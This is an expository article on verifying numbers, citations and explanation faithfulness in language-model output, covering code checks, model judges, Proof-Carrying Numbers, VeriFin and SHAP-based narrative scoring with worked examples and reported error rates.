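# Checking numbers and citations in model-written text: code checks and model judges

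## Which claims can be checked, and by what

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to write new text in reply to an instruction. People use language models to draft company summaries, medical overviews, explanations of why a lender turned someone down and entire research papers, all of which are full of numbers and references. Most of the numbers are right. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, sampled 300 numbers that models had added or changed while revising research papers and found that about 4% were wrong. The wrong numbers looked ordinary. For example, a model printed a difference of 24 percentage points as 48 and a change of −3.05% as −3.0%.

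Hardly any reader would notice either error, but a short program with the raw data can catch both. No short program can judge, for example, whether a cited article supports the sentence that cites it or whether a customer could follow the explanation. Such questions need a reader, and increasingly that reader is another language model.

Suppose a model has written this about an imaginary company:

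> Revenue rose from $40 million to $50 million, a 20% increase (Lee 2024), mainly because prices went up.

A claim is a statement in a text that can be true or false on its own. One sentence can contain several claims that need different kinds of evidence.

| Part of the sentence | What a checker needs | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The rise is 20% | Only the text | Code: the rise is 25% |
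| Revenue was $40 million, then $50 million | A table of the company's accounts | Code, once someone has picked the right rows |
| Lee 2024 exists | The reference list and a bibliographic database | Mostly code |
| Lee says this | The cited work | A human or model reader |
| Prices were the main reason | Data on prices and sales, and a view about causes | Partly code, partly judgement |
| The sentence is clear | A definition of clarity | Judgement |

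The percentage is easy to check. A rise of $10 million on a base of $40 million is 10/40, or 25%; the 20% comes from dividing by the later figure, $50 million. But someone still has to choose a tolerance. If the company rounded both revenue figures to the nearest million, the true rise could be anywhere between 22.2% and 27.8%, so the program should accept 23% and still flag 20%. The program also can't determine which number to correct. If revenue had gone from $40 million to $48 million, the 20% would be right and the $50 million wrong.

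Finding that out requires the accounts. Code can compare the 40 and the 50 with a table, but it must check them against revenue rather than profit, for the right two years and in the same currency. Finding a 40 and a 50 somewhere in the accounts proves very little, because "Revenue fell from $50 million to $40 million" contains the same two numbers. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) makes this point about account limits, where matching names and figures does not establish whether a balance is above or below the limit.

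The reference needs two checks. The first is whether Lee 2024 exists. Many works could match "Lee 2024", so a program has to take the full entry from the reference list and search for the one real work it points to, a step called reference resolution. If the search finds nothing, the model may have invented the work, or the database may not cover it. The second check is whether the work contains the claims that the sentence attributes to it, and someone has to read the work to find out. The reader must also decide which claims the reference covers. It comes after the percentage and before the cause, so it presumably covers the figures and not the prices, but the sentence is ambiguous.

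The stated cause can be partly checked and is partly a matter of judgement. If the accounts show that average prices rose by 19% and the number of units sold by 5%, together these explain the 25% growth in sales (1.19 × 1.05 ≈ 1.25), and "mainly" is a fair description of the price rise's share. The accounts can't show whether sales would have grown faster without the price rise.

A checker needs a definition of clarity before judging it, because clarity is not true or false in this way. Researchers don't agree on definitions even for narrower qualities of style. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) looks at three papers in which models rated the "fluency" of the same standard set of summaries. One paper gave the model no definition, another made up its own, and the rating scales ranged from 1–3 to 1–100.

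### Three kinds of checker

A code check is a test by a fixed program, which gives the same verdict every time on the same input. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using one wherever one exists, because eloquence won't get a wrong answer past it. Code checks can still be wrong. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes small programs that check proposed counterexamples to mathematical statements. When people reviewed 177 of the programs' decisions, they found 97.7% of them correct. A fixed program will repeat its errors until someone finds and repairs the fault.

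A model judge is a language model given an instruction such as "Does the attached article support this sentence? Answer yes, no or cannot tell." It can be asked nearly any question that can be put into words, but it makes errors. Pezeshkpour (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, describes model judges as expressive but hard to control, and executable checks as reliable but often limited in what they can do. A judge may score the same text differently on two runs. It also tends to be lenient with text it wrote, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* insists on separating the maker from the checker. Chehbouni and colleagues add a distinction from the social sciences between reliability, which random errors reduce, and validity, which systematic errors reduce. A judge that always mistook long answers for good ones would be consistent but wrong, and running it ten times would not reveal the problem.

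Many checks of prose combine a model with code. The model acts as an extractor, turning a sentence into separate fields, because code cannot do arithmetic on the sentence itself. From the revenue sentence, the extractor should produce roughly these fields: quantity = revenue, start = 40, end = 50, unit = million dollars, stated change = +20%. One line of code then computes the actual change of 25%, compares it with the stated 20% and flags the mismatch.

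An extractor can be a fixed program, such as a pattern that matches "from X to Y, a Z% increase". That pattern would miss "at $50 million, revenue was up a fifth on last year's $40 million", so developers often use a language model instead. The check then depends on what the model writes into the fields. The model may enter the percentage as 25 instead of 20 because 25 fits the other two figures, and the code then compares 25 with 25 and passes the error. The model may also skip the percentage, in which case the code makes no comparison and the user sees no flag, just as with a correct number. If the extractor picks up 80% of the wrong numbers in a text, the code can catch at most 80% of them, even if its arithmetic is flawless.

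To make extraction safer, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, have two models extract numerical statements independently. The code checks only the statements on which both models agree, and the rest go on a list of unverified items. Nguyen and Bagci avoid third-party extraction by requiring the model that writes a number to also write a few lines of code that compute it from the raw data. A fixed program then reruns that code. People recomputed a batch of numbers by hand and found 16 errors, 14 of which this check had caught. In both misses, the model's code computed a closely related quantity instead of the one the text described. In one case, it counted 14 data series where only 12 were distinct. Checking the arithmetic can't catch such errors because it doesn't test whether the code matches the text.

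A language model can also write the checking program once, in advance. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* acknowledges that this shifts the dependence on a model without removing it. But people can audit the program once, whereas a model judge may make new mistakes on every text.

### Faithfulness and factual accuracy

A text is factually accurate if it agrees with the world, whatever its source contains. It is faithful if it agrees with what it ought to report, such as a document or a data table. If Lee's article contains the 20% as a misprint, the percentage in the sentence is faithful to Lee but false. If Lee never mentions prices, but prices really were the reason, the end of the sentence is true but unfaithful as a summary of Lee.

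*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from factual accuracy for answers that come with a short reference answer. An answer fails on faithfulness if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. It fails on factual accuracy only if it contains a claim that contradicts the reference, or a specific claim, such as a date or a name, that is false. An answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference therefore fails only on faithfulness. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 110 of 300 answers, judged by human labels of factual accuracy, when it was told to apply the faithfulness criterion. It wrongly flagged 20 of the same answers when the instruction spelled out the accuracy criterion.

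Faithfulness is as useful a test as factuality. For example, someone who asks for a summary of a contract wants it to contain only what the contract says. Writers use "hallucination" for failures of both kinds, which makes the two easy to confuse. *HalluLens* (2025) argues for reserving the word for text that departs from the user's input or the model's training data, and calling disagreement with the world a failure of factuality.

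Faithfulness can also mean that an explanation accurately reflects the reasoning behind a model's prediction. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this sense from faithfulness as support from the input. The explanation sense goes back at least to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), whose *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* contrasts it with plausibility, meaning how convincing people find an explanation.

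*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how a citation can be correct even if the model didn't use the cited document to reach its answer. Someone asks for the capital of Germany, and a model answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have produced "Berlin" from its training and attached a suitable document afterwards. The printed answer is identical either way. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were attached afterwards.

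Careful reading cannot separate these cases. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in the evaluation, because a person who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need one. Researchers use indirect tests instead, such as deleting the words cited as decisive in an explanation and checking whether the model's decision changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that such tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary with the task and the model. Checking is easier when the decision comes from a written rule. For example, if a lender refuses every applicant with an income below $30,000, code can compare the stated reason with the rule.

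### Measuring a checker

If 100 of 1,000 claims are wrong, the prevalence of errors (the share of all claims that are wrong) is 10%. A checker flags 80 of the 100 wrong claims, so its detection rate (also called sensitivity or recall) is 80%. It also flags 45 of the 900 correct claims, so its false-positive rate is 5%. Of its 125 flags, 80 point to real errors, so its precision is 64%. Precision, unlike the detection rate and the false-positive rate, falls when errors become rarer, even if the checker stays the same.

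Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor measure of a judge when errors are rare. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compare two judges on 1,000 items, 83 of which were violations. A judge that never flagged anything would have been 91.7% accurate, more than either of the two. The judge with 90% accuracy found only 57% of the violations, while the one with 85% accuracy found 76%.

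The share of items that a checker flags is not the share that are wrong, either. In the example of the 1,000 claims the checker flags 12.5%, against a true 10%. If D is the detection rate, F the false-positive rate and x the prevalence, the flagged share y is

y = D·x + F·(1 − x), and therefore x = (y − F) / (D − F).

With the numbers above, (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.10, as it should be. This correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, is important when the judge is weak. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers, so a set of entirely incorrect answers would still score 30%. But neither this correction nor any other formula can recover the true number of errors when a judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that did this on one deployment, and that found roughly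 a fifth of the known patterns of failure in a working system.

Sometimes a checker should answer "cannot tell" and pass the item to another checker or a person. For example, a model that has only the abstract of Lee's article should abstain on a figure from the body. Khatchadourian asks that an evaluation report missing evidence as missing, rather than give a perfect score because it found no problems. An evaluation should also report abstentions alongside error rates, since a checker can look very accurate by answering only the easy questions.

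For support and clarity there is often no answer key, only the opinions of two readers. The usual measure is then Cohen's kappa, which is the readers' agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two readers each mark half of 100 claims as unsupported and give the same verdict on 80, we would expect them to agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6.

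Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most labels, if nearly all items have the same correct label. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed on 92.6% of their labels but had a kappa of 0.067, because they labeled almost everything "correct" and chance would have produced nearly as much agreement.

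## Numbers taken from a data source: Proof-Carrying Numbers and VeriFin

When a model answers questions from a database, the surrounding software has a log of the rows the model received, so code can compare the printed number with the stored one. This check is useful because models get numbers wrong even when they are given the source. In *StatGPT*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper, Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT for the growth rates of the G7 economies from 2018 to 2025. According to the Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026), the response was correct 34% of the time when they repeated the request in one conversation, and 17% when they started a new conversation each time. When they loaded the IMF report that contains the figures, it was correct 14% of the time, though that result comes from only five requests.

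### How Proof-Carrying Numbers works

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, a World Bank paper (Solatorio, 2025), proposes that software should show a number as verified only after comparing it with the source. Suppose someone asks how fast the Philippine economy grew in 2024.

1. The model requests the data, and a retrieval program returns a record. It has an identifier (0328), an indicator (GDP growth), a country, a year, a unit and a value, 5.69201612823412%.
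2. The model writes its answer and wraps the number in a tag that carries the identifier. It might write 5.69 and tag it with 0328.
3. A fixed program, the verifier, looks up record 0328 and compares the tagged number with the stored value under a stated policy.
4. The display software adds a badge if the two match and a warning if they don't. A number without a tag gets no mark at all.

Solatorio calls the record a "claim", though it is a row of data rather than a statement in a text, and calls the tagged number a "claim-bound token".

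Four kinds of policy define what counts as a match. Under exact match, the two values must be equal. Under rounding, they must be equal after the verifier rounds both to a set number of decimals. An alias policy allows for scale, so 362 with the scale "thousand" matches a stored 362,000. A tolerance policy accepts a number within a set distance of the stored value, but only if the text includes a word such as "about". If 5.8% is within a 2% tolerance of the stored value, "about 5.8%" would pass but a plain "5.8%" would not.

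Solatorio suggests exact equality for drug doses, one decimal for economic growth and looser rules for journalism. The choice matters a great deal. Here is how five possible answers fare against the stored 5.69201612823412:

| Number displayed | Exact match | Two decimals | One decimal | Whole number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.69 | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 5.7 | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
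| 5.96 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| 5.6 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| 6 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Rounding to one decimal gives sensible results. The rounded 5.7 passes, and 5.96, which is 5.69 with two digits swapped, fails because it rounds to 6.0. Exact match is too strict for ordinary prose. In Solatorio's demonstration, the model wrote 5.69 and got a warning. Whole-number rounding is too loose. It is meant to allow "6%", but the verifier rounds both the displayed and the stored number, so anything that rounds to 6 gets a badge, including the misquoted 5.96 and 5.6. A safer rule would round only the stored value, to as many decimals as the model displayed, so "6" would still pass and 5.6 would fail.

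### The four guarantees

Solatorio proves four main properties of the verifier. Each proof is a sentence or two long, because the properties follow almost directly from how the program works.

Soundness means that every number with a badge matches some record under the policy. It holds because the verifier gives a badge only after finding the match. Completeness under honest tokens means that a number gets a badge if the model tags it with a real record and the values match under the policy. It holds because the verifier is a fixed program with no step that rejects a valid match. Fail-closed behaviour means that a number stays unverified if it has no tag, a made-up identifier or a value that doesn't match. "Unverified" is the default label, and only a successful comparison changes it. The model can't change it by typing a tick or the word "verified", because the display software ignores such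 text when it assigns the label.

Under the fourth property, monotonicity, a stricter policy can remove badges but never add any, because a looser policy, as Solatorio defines it, permits every comparison that the stricter one permits. Rounding to fewer decimals doesn't always make a policy looser in this sense. Suppose the stored value is 5.648, the model writes 5.65 and the verifier rounds halves up. Both numbers round to 5.65 at two decimals, so they match, but at one decimal they round to 5.6 and 5.7 and no longer match. To guarantee monotonicity, a developer who loosens the policy has to keep the two-decimal rule and add the one-decimal rule as an alternative.

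### What a badge doesn't cover

The verifier compares two values and doesn't check the sentence around them. If the model writes "The Philippine economy grew by 5.7% in 2023" and tags the number with the 2024 record, the number still gets a badge under one-decimal rounding. The record includes the year, but the comparison doesn't use it. The number would also get a badge if the sentence were about Vietnam. A reader who hovers over the badge can see the record's details and may notice the mismatch, but readers don't have to do this.

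The alias rule, as Solatorio writes it, only partly covers scale. It requires that some permitted scale make the two numbers equal. If a policy permits both thousands and millions, the software also has to check which word the model printed. Otherwise "362 million" could pass against a stored 362,000.

Proof-Carrying Numbers doesn't cover figures that combine several values. For example, no record contains the 0.2 in "growth was 0.2 points higher than the year before", so the model can't tag it and the number stays unmarked. Solatorio leaves such figures to future work and suggests that the verifier could recompute them from the records with a fixed function. Nguyen and Bagci's method, in which the model supplies code for each number, already covers them.

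A sentence can also mislead when its number is correct. "Growth collapsed to just 5.7%" gets the same badge as a neutral statement. Solatorio warns that readers may take the badge as approval of the whole answer, and the World Bank's user guide for its own chatbot, *Data analysis (Data360)*, says the badge is "not legal or audit sign-off". The badge shows that a number agrees with the database, which may itself be wrong.

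This applies only to numbers the model tags. If it leaves half the correct numbers untagged, those look as doubtful as invented ones. Solatorio reports that models added tags fairly reliably in "early experiments", but gives no figures.

The World Bank uses the protocol in Data360 Chat, which answers questions about development statistics and can show the badges, according to the bank's *Data AI Chatbot*. The bank has also released the code for other developers as *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*. But neither the paper nor the documentation reports an error rate or a test with users.

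The closest measurements come from *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026), which tested a similar design. A program picked the best credit cards for a household's spending, and a model explained the choice. For each statement, the model also had to list the numbers, names and evidence it relied on. Code then compared the listed numbers with the permitted ones, character by character. In 150 explanations from each model, the code found 388 number errors by GPT-4o-mini (a small model from 2024), 182 by Llama 3.3 70B and none by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

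Some of these errors were only differences of format, such as 2400.0 for 2400.00. When three people reviewed 25 of the statements, they all accepted four that the code had rejected, mainly for this reason. They also all rejected one that the code had passed because the model had listed nothing for it to check. PCN would avoid the first problem because it compares values, not strings. It would also handle the second more safely, by leaving the number unmarked.

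Gupta's code also required each type of statement to cite the matching type of evidence, which PCN does not. For example, a comparison of two cards had to cite a record showing which card wins in a spending category. Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied every number correctly, but 47.9% of its statements failed, nearly all because they broke this rule. The rule is strict, and many of those statements may well have been true. Still, the result suggests that a good model finds it harder to pick the right record than to copy digits from it.

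A system can also rule out copying errors by never having the model copy numbers. In the IMF's StatGPT, the model only translates the question into a database query, and the official database supplies the figure. The model can still query the wrong series, so Tebrake and colleagues want statistical agencies to describe their data in enough detail to make queries unambiguous.

### How VeriFin checks a calculation

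Wrong records and wrong calculations are common in answers about company filings, the financial reports that US companies submit to their regulator. Two papers on these answers, *Fin-RATE* (2026) and *FinSAgent* (2026), sort numerical errors into the same four groups: imprecise rounding, wrong units or scales (such as millions for billions), figures from the wrong fiscal period, and correct figures used in the wrong formula. *Fin-RATE* also has a category for answers about the wrong metric. PCN handles rounding errors well, unit and scale errors partly, and the others hardly at all.

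*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) is designed to catch all of them. The system takes a question and a model's numerical answer, works out the correct answer from the filing, and compares the two answers. It relies on XBRL, a format in which each figure in a filing carries machine-readable labels for what it measures, its period and its unit.

One language model answers a question such as "What were Apple's total operating expenses in fiscal 2025?" A language model also drafts a plan for the check, which states the quantity, inputs, period, units and formula. Fixed code then tries to confirm each part of the plan without using the answer. For each input, or operand, it looks for a figure in the filing with the right label, period and unit, and uses that figure even if the model wrote down a different one. The formula must come from the question, the sums the company declares in its XBRL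 data, a registry of 59 standard metrics or a definition in the filing. If the code can't confirm an input or find a clear formula, the verdict is Abstain.

For Apple the inputs are research and development ($34,550 million) and selling, general and administrative expenses ($27,601 million), which add up to $62,151 million. The last step hands these facts to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of equations and inequalities can all be true together:

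x₁ = 34,550, x₂ = 27,601, v = x₁ + x₂, |v − answer| ≤ 0.5

If the model answered 62,151, all four conditions can hold and the verdict is Verified. If it answered 57,467, which is Apple's total for 2024, they can't all hold and the verdict is Violated. Plain subtraction would settle a case this simple, but Z3 also reports which conditions conflict, and the system can pass this on to the model. With such feedback, Qwen3-30B corrected 46.3% of its rejected wrong answers on the first try, compared with 6.5% when it was only asked to try again. The two groups contained different answers, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much the feedback helped.

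The 0.5 in the last condition sets the tolerance at half a unit in the last place the filing reports. Apple reports in millions, so the tolerance is half a million dollars. For a percentage with one decimal, it is 0.05 percentage points. Unlike a PCN policy, this tolerance depends on the precision of the filing, not the precision of the answer. Read literally, the condition rejects "$62.2 billion", which is correctly rounded but $49 million away from the computed total.

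The tolerance is also tight for sums. If the two expenses were 34,550.4 and 27,601.4, the filing would round them to 34,550 and 27,601, and round their total of 62,151.8 to 62,152. Adding the printed inputs gives 62,151, so VeriFin would reject an answer copied correctly from the filing's own total because it is off by one million. The usual remedy in accounting is to let the tolerance grow with the number of inputs.

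The table compares how the two designs handle some possible answers to the Apple question when PCN's database contains the yearly totals, the model tags its numbers and VeriFin's plan is right.

| Answer (in $ million unless stated) | What went wrong | PCN | VeriFin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62,511 | Swapped digits | Warning | Violated |
| 57,467 | Total for 2024 | Badge, if tagged with the 2024 record | Violated |
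| 62,151 thousand | Wrong scale | Depends on whether the software reads the word "thousand" | Violated |
| 283,111 | Added the cost of goods sold | No badge, since no record contains this sum | Violated |
| "Costs spiralled to 62,151" | Misleading wording | Badge | Verified |

VeriFin therefore closes the gaps for periods, units and derived figures, but not for wording. It checks a single number given in answer to a question, not the sentence around it.

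### How well VeriFin works

Hall and colleagues built a test set, XBRLFiling, of 600 questions about the annual reports of 28 US companies. They removed the requested figure from the evidence, so that a model had to compute it. They also used 67 numerical questions from FinanceBench and 403 from TAT-DQA, two existing collections of questions about financial documents. Six models answered the questions, and VeriFin checked the answers. On XBRLFiling, four of the models produced these results:

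| Answer model | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 | 73 | 0 | 482 | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B | 304 | 63 | 0 | 231 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 455 | 46 | 0 | 92 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 560 | 37 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Across all 18 combinations of model and test set, including this one, VeriFin accepted about 3,000 answers, and all those that Hall and colleagues could check were correct. They call this 100% precision, where precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct.

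VeriFin's flags are much less precise when it checks a strong model. It rejected 40 of GPT-5.5's answers, but only 3 of those were wrong. The other 37 were only 6% of GPT-5.5's 597 correct answers, but they made up most of the rejections because the model made very few mistakes. For the weakest model in the table, 87% of the rejections were justified, even though VeriFin rejected two thirds of that model's correct answers.

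Three other methods checked the answers of four of the models. A plain model judge read the evidence and accepted or rejected each answer. FinDVer had Claude Haiku 4.5 reason over retrieved passages before giving a verdict. VerifierFC had GPT-4o-mini write ten chains of reasoning and used a separately trained model to choose the best. For Qwen3-30B's answers on XBRLFiling, the judge accepted 87 wrong answers, FinDVer 34 and VerifierFC 27, but VerifierFC gave a verdict on only 28.7% of the questions. The judge accepted 166 correct answers and VeriFin accepted 304, so the judge wasn't simply more lenient than VeriFin.

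On GPT-5.5's TAT-DQA answers, the judge was 92.1% accurate, slightly above VeriFin's 91.3%. But the counts imply that the judge accepted about 400 of the 403 answers, including 31 wrong ones, so it caught few of the errors.

VeriFin abstained on at most 2.7% of the XBRLFiling questions, in large part because Hall and colleagues built those questions from the sums that companies declare in their XBRL data, and VeriFin uses the same sums to check the answers. It abstained far more often on the other two sets, on 20% to 38% of the TAT-DQA questions and 18% to 51% of the FinanceBench ones. Even those sets somewhat favoured VeriFin, because Hall and colleagues kept only TAT-DQA questions with matching XBRL data, and 19 of the 59 metrics in the registry are there specifically for FinanceBench. The FinanceBench samples are also small. For two of the models, VeriFin accepted only ten answers, all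 correct, which is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 69%.

In many of the abstentions that Hall and colleagues reviewed, the filing contained the necessary figures, but the code couldn't connect them to the terms in the question. Many false rejections came from the plan. In two cases, VeriFin did the arithmetic correctly but for a different question. In the first, it compared a correct answer for fiscal 2025 with figures for 2026. In the second, it mistook the value of a company's property and equipment after depreciation for the value before depreciation, and then subtracted depreciation again.

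An error in the plan could also let a wrong answer through. If the answering model and the planning model both misread which year the question is about, the answer will agree with the facts the code looks up, and the verdict will be Verified. Hall and colleagues didn't observe this in their tests. It is most likely when the question is ambiguous, or when the same model writes both the answer and the plan.

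## Explanations of a prediction: comparing the prose with the attribution table

VeriFin and Proof-Carrying Numbers check single numbers. An explanation of a prediction can be wrong in more ways, because it names several factors, ranks them by importance and states which way each one pushed the prediction. Code can check all of this if it has a table of the factors to compare with the text.

Such a table usually comes from SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017. It splits one prediction into signed contributions, one for each input, or feature. Suppose a program gives students an average 60% chance of passing a course, but gives one student 41%. Knowing only about this student's past failures would lower the prediction to 50%, and knowing only how often the student goes out would lower it to 55%. The failures lower the prediction by 10 points if SHAP adds them first and by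 14 points (from 55% to 41%) if it adds them second. SHAP averages these to get −12. Going out gets −7, the average of −5 and −9. The 60% starting point and the two contributions add up exactly to the prediction: 60 − 12 − 7 = 41. With more features, SHAP averages over every possible order.

### From the table to prose and back

Few students could make much use of "failures −0.12, going out −0.07", so developers ask language models to put the table into words. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) give the model the predicted probability and the four features with the largest contributions, positive or negative. Each row of the table contains a feature's contribution, its value for this person, its average value and a short description. The model has to write a story of about ten sentences that makes the order and direction of the contributions clear and suggests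 why each feature might matter.

A second model, the extractor, then turns the story back into fields. It receives the story and the feature descriptions but not the contributions, so it can't copy the right answers from the table. For each feature it writes down three things:

- the rank, meaning how important the story makes the feature seem compared with the others
- the sign, meaning whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction
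- the value, if the story gives an exact number.

Code compares these fields with the table. This makes sense because model judges are weaker at verifying numbers than at rating broad qualities, according to research reviewed in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026).

This check does not cover the suggested reasons. If a story about a football prediction explains that fouls hurt a team because people dislike aggressive play, nothing in the table can confirm that reason. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to detect bad reasons with perplexity, which measures how unlikely a language model finds a piece of text. Perplexity rose for 42 of 47 reasons that they had made unreasonable by hand. It did not rise consistently when models wrote stories from tables with reversed signs, perhaps because the models made even those stories sound sensible.

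### Scoring a narrative

He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, use the same three fields ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). For M narratives with n features each, they calculate

accuracy = (matching entries + missing entries) / (M × n)

separately for ranks, signs and values. One of their examples is a narrative about a student with three errors among its four features:

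| Measure | Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Past failures and going out have swapped places | 2/4 = 50% |
| Sign | Weekend drinking counts in the student's favour instead of against | 3/4 = 75% |
| Value | The figure for going out is 5 instead of 4 | 3/4 = 75% |

The swap counts twice because it puts two features in the wrong place. The size of the contributions makes no difference, so swapping two nearly equal features counts as much as swapping the largest with the smallest.

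The newer formula counts missing entries as correct. If the narrative gave figures for only two of the four features, and one was wrong, value accuracy would still be 75%. The original formula, from Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, leaves missing entries out of the calculation, which would give 50%. It is reasonable not to penalise a readable text for writing "many absences" instead of "12 absences", but the newer formula also gives 100% to a narrative without any figures, so a model could raise its score by deleting a wrong figure. The original formula has a different flaw, which is that it ignores any feature the narrative mentions that doesn't exist in the data.

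### Plausible mistakes

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) used the original formula to test five models on 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education. Each narrative had to explain the three most important features.

| Model | Rank accuracy | Sign accuracy | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
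| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 94.4% | 99.8% |
| Mistral Large | 80.5% | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 72.8% | 76.2% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72.5% | 71.2% | 95.5% |

Even the small models usually copied values correctly, but they got more than a fifth of the directions wrong. In 86% of the direction errors, the model presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. For example, in one dataset, one to five years of work experience always helped employees, but GPT-4o mini counted it against them in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had this much experience. As a result, the model got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37% of the women, compared with 70% of the men, a gap that an overall accuracy figure would not show.

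Models seem to make these mistakes because of prior assumptions about what should matter. When Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed all the signs in the table, models changed between 15% and 31% of them back. They did this especially often when the table showed past failures helping a student. The narrative is supposed to explain what the program did, even where a teacher would probably expect the opposite, because the person checking the program needs to know if it rewards failures.

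A fluent explanation can omit the main reason for a prediction and cite factors that pushed the other way. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, describe an applicant with an income of $92,000 who asked for a loan of the same size. A scoring program put the risk of default at 94%, mainly because of the loan amount. The explanation written by Phi-2, a small language model, omitted the amount. It attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income, home ownership status and plan to fund a venture, although age, income and the venture plan had all lowered the risk. This is a single case with a weak model, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

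Pratama and Tseng propose three tests that would have caught it. The narrative may name only features that were in the prompt, the direction it gives for each feature must match the table, and the most important feature must appear. The last test is a useful addition to sign accuracy, which covers only the features a narrative mentions. If a narrative fails, they recommend replacing it with a fixed template.

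### Revising until the check passes

A system can send a bad narrative back with a list of errors instead of discarding it. He and Martens tested this on 100 predictions, 20 from each of five datasets: student performance, football awards, credit, diabetes and stroke. They had an older DeepSeek model write the first versions four times and kept the worst set, to leave room for improvement.

They then built five systems and ran each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Mistral Medium 3.1, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. In the basic system, the writing model receives only the names of the features with errors and the type of each error, such as "rank" or "value". The critic system adds instructions on what to change, condensed by a language model. The critic-rule system gives the same instructions uncondensed. The last two systems each add a coherence editor to one of the critic systems. The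 editor is another language model that looks for abrupt transitions and poor structure.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of unfaithful narratives, meaning those with at least one reported error, changed as follows:

| System | At the start | After one revision | After two revisions | Final rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 30 | 6 | 3 | 99.0% |
| Critic | 30 | 13 | 9 | 96.0% |
| Critic-rule | 30 | 10 | 8 | 96.0% |
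| Critic with coherence editor | 30 | 20 | 28 | 86.0% |
| Critic-rule with coherence editor | 30 | 22 | 25 | 87.8% |

The basic system probably did best here because Claude could work out the corrections from the table, which was still in its instructions. Weaker models needed more help. Mistral's basic system ended with 21 unfaithful narratives, and its critic system with 8. Narrative length also matters. When the narratives covered eight features instead of four, final rank accuracy in the critic-rule system ranged from 80% to 97%, depending on the model.

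### Why coherence editing did harm

The coherence editor undid much of the progress. Rank accuracy started at 90.5% and fell in both systems that used the editor. It fell on four of the five datasets in the critic-rule version and on three in the other version, which stayed level on the credit dataset. Mistral's rank accuracy fell further, from about 90% to 75%.

The main reason is that these narratives express importance largely through the order of features. In one credit narrative, a negative factor (other instalment plans) came between two positive ones. The editor called this disjointed and asked the writer to move it after all the positive factors. The change may improve the prose, but it makes the instalment plans look less important than they were. In other cases the editor suggested reversing the stated direction of a feature's effect to fit common sense. Such changes seem to have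 been less common or easier to repair, since sign accuracy with Claude still rose from 96% to 98%.

Part of the difference comes from when the systems stop revising. Without the editor, the system stops revising a narrative once it passes the check, so the 70 that passed at the start stayed unchanged. With the editor, every narrative goes through both revisions, and a good one can get worse. He and Martens didn't test the editor with the original stopping rule, so we can't tell from their results how much of the difference comes from the editor and how much from the stopping rule.

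They also didn't measure how much the editing improved the text, but concluded from examples that it generally helped (a later section covers how well model judges rate clarity). A writer can avoid the conflict by grouping the positive factors together and still calling the instalment plans "the second most important factor". An editor given the ranks could ask for that wording.

### How far to trust the extractor

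All these scores depend on the extractor reading the narrative correctly. One football narrative had the features in the right order, but it described ball possession as "slightly" improving the team's odds and shots on goal as giving a "minor" boost, which makes it hard to tell which effect is stronger. Some models extracted the wrong order, so the system reported an error that wasn't there.

As with VeriFin, most flags can be false alarms once few real errors remain. In one experiment, He and Martens let the critic-rule system run for up to nine revisions. At the end, it still flagged 27 narratives across the five models as unfaithful. He and Martens read them and attributed 23 of the flags to extraction mistakes, so only 4 (15%) were right.

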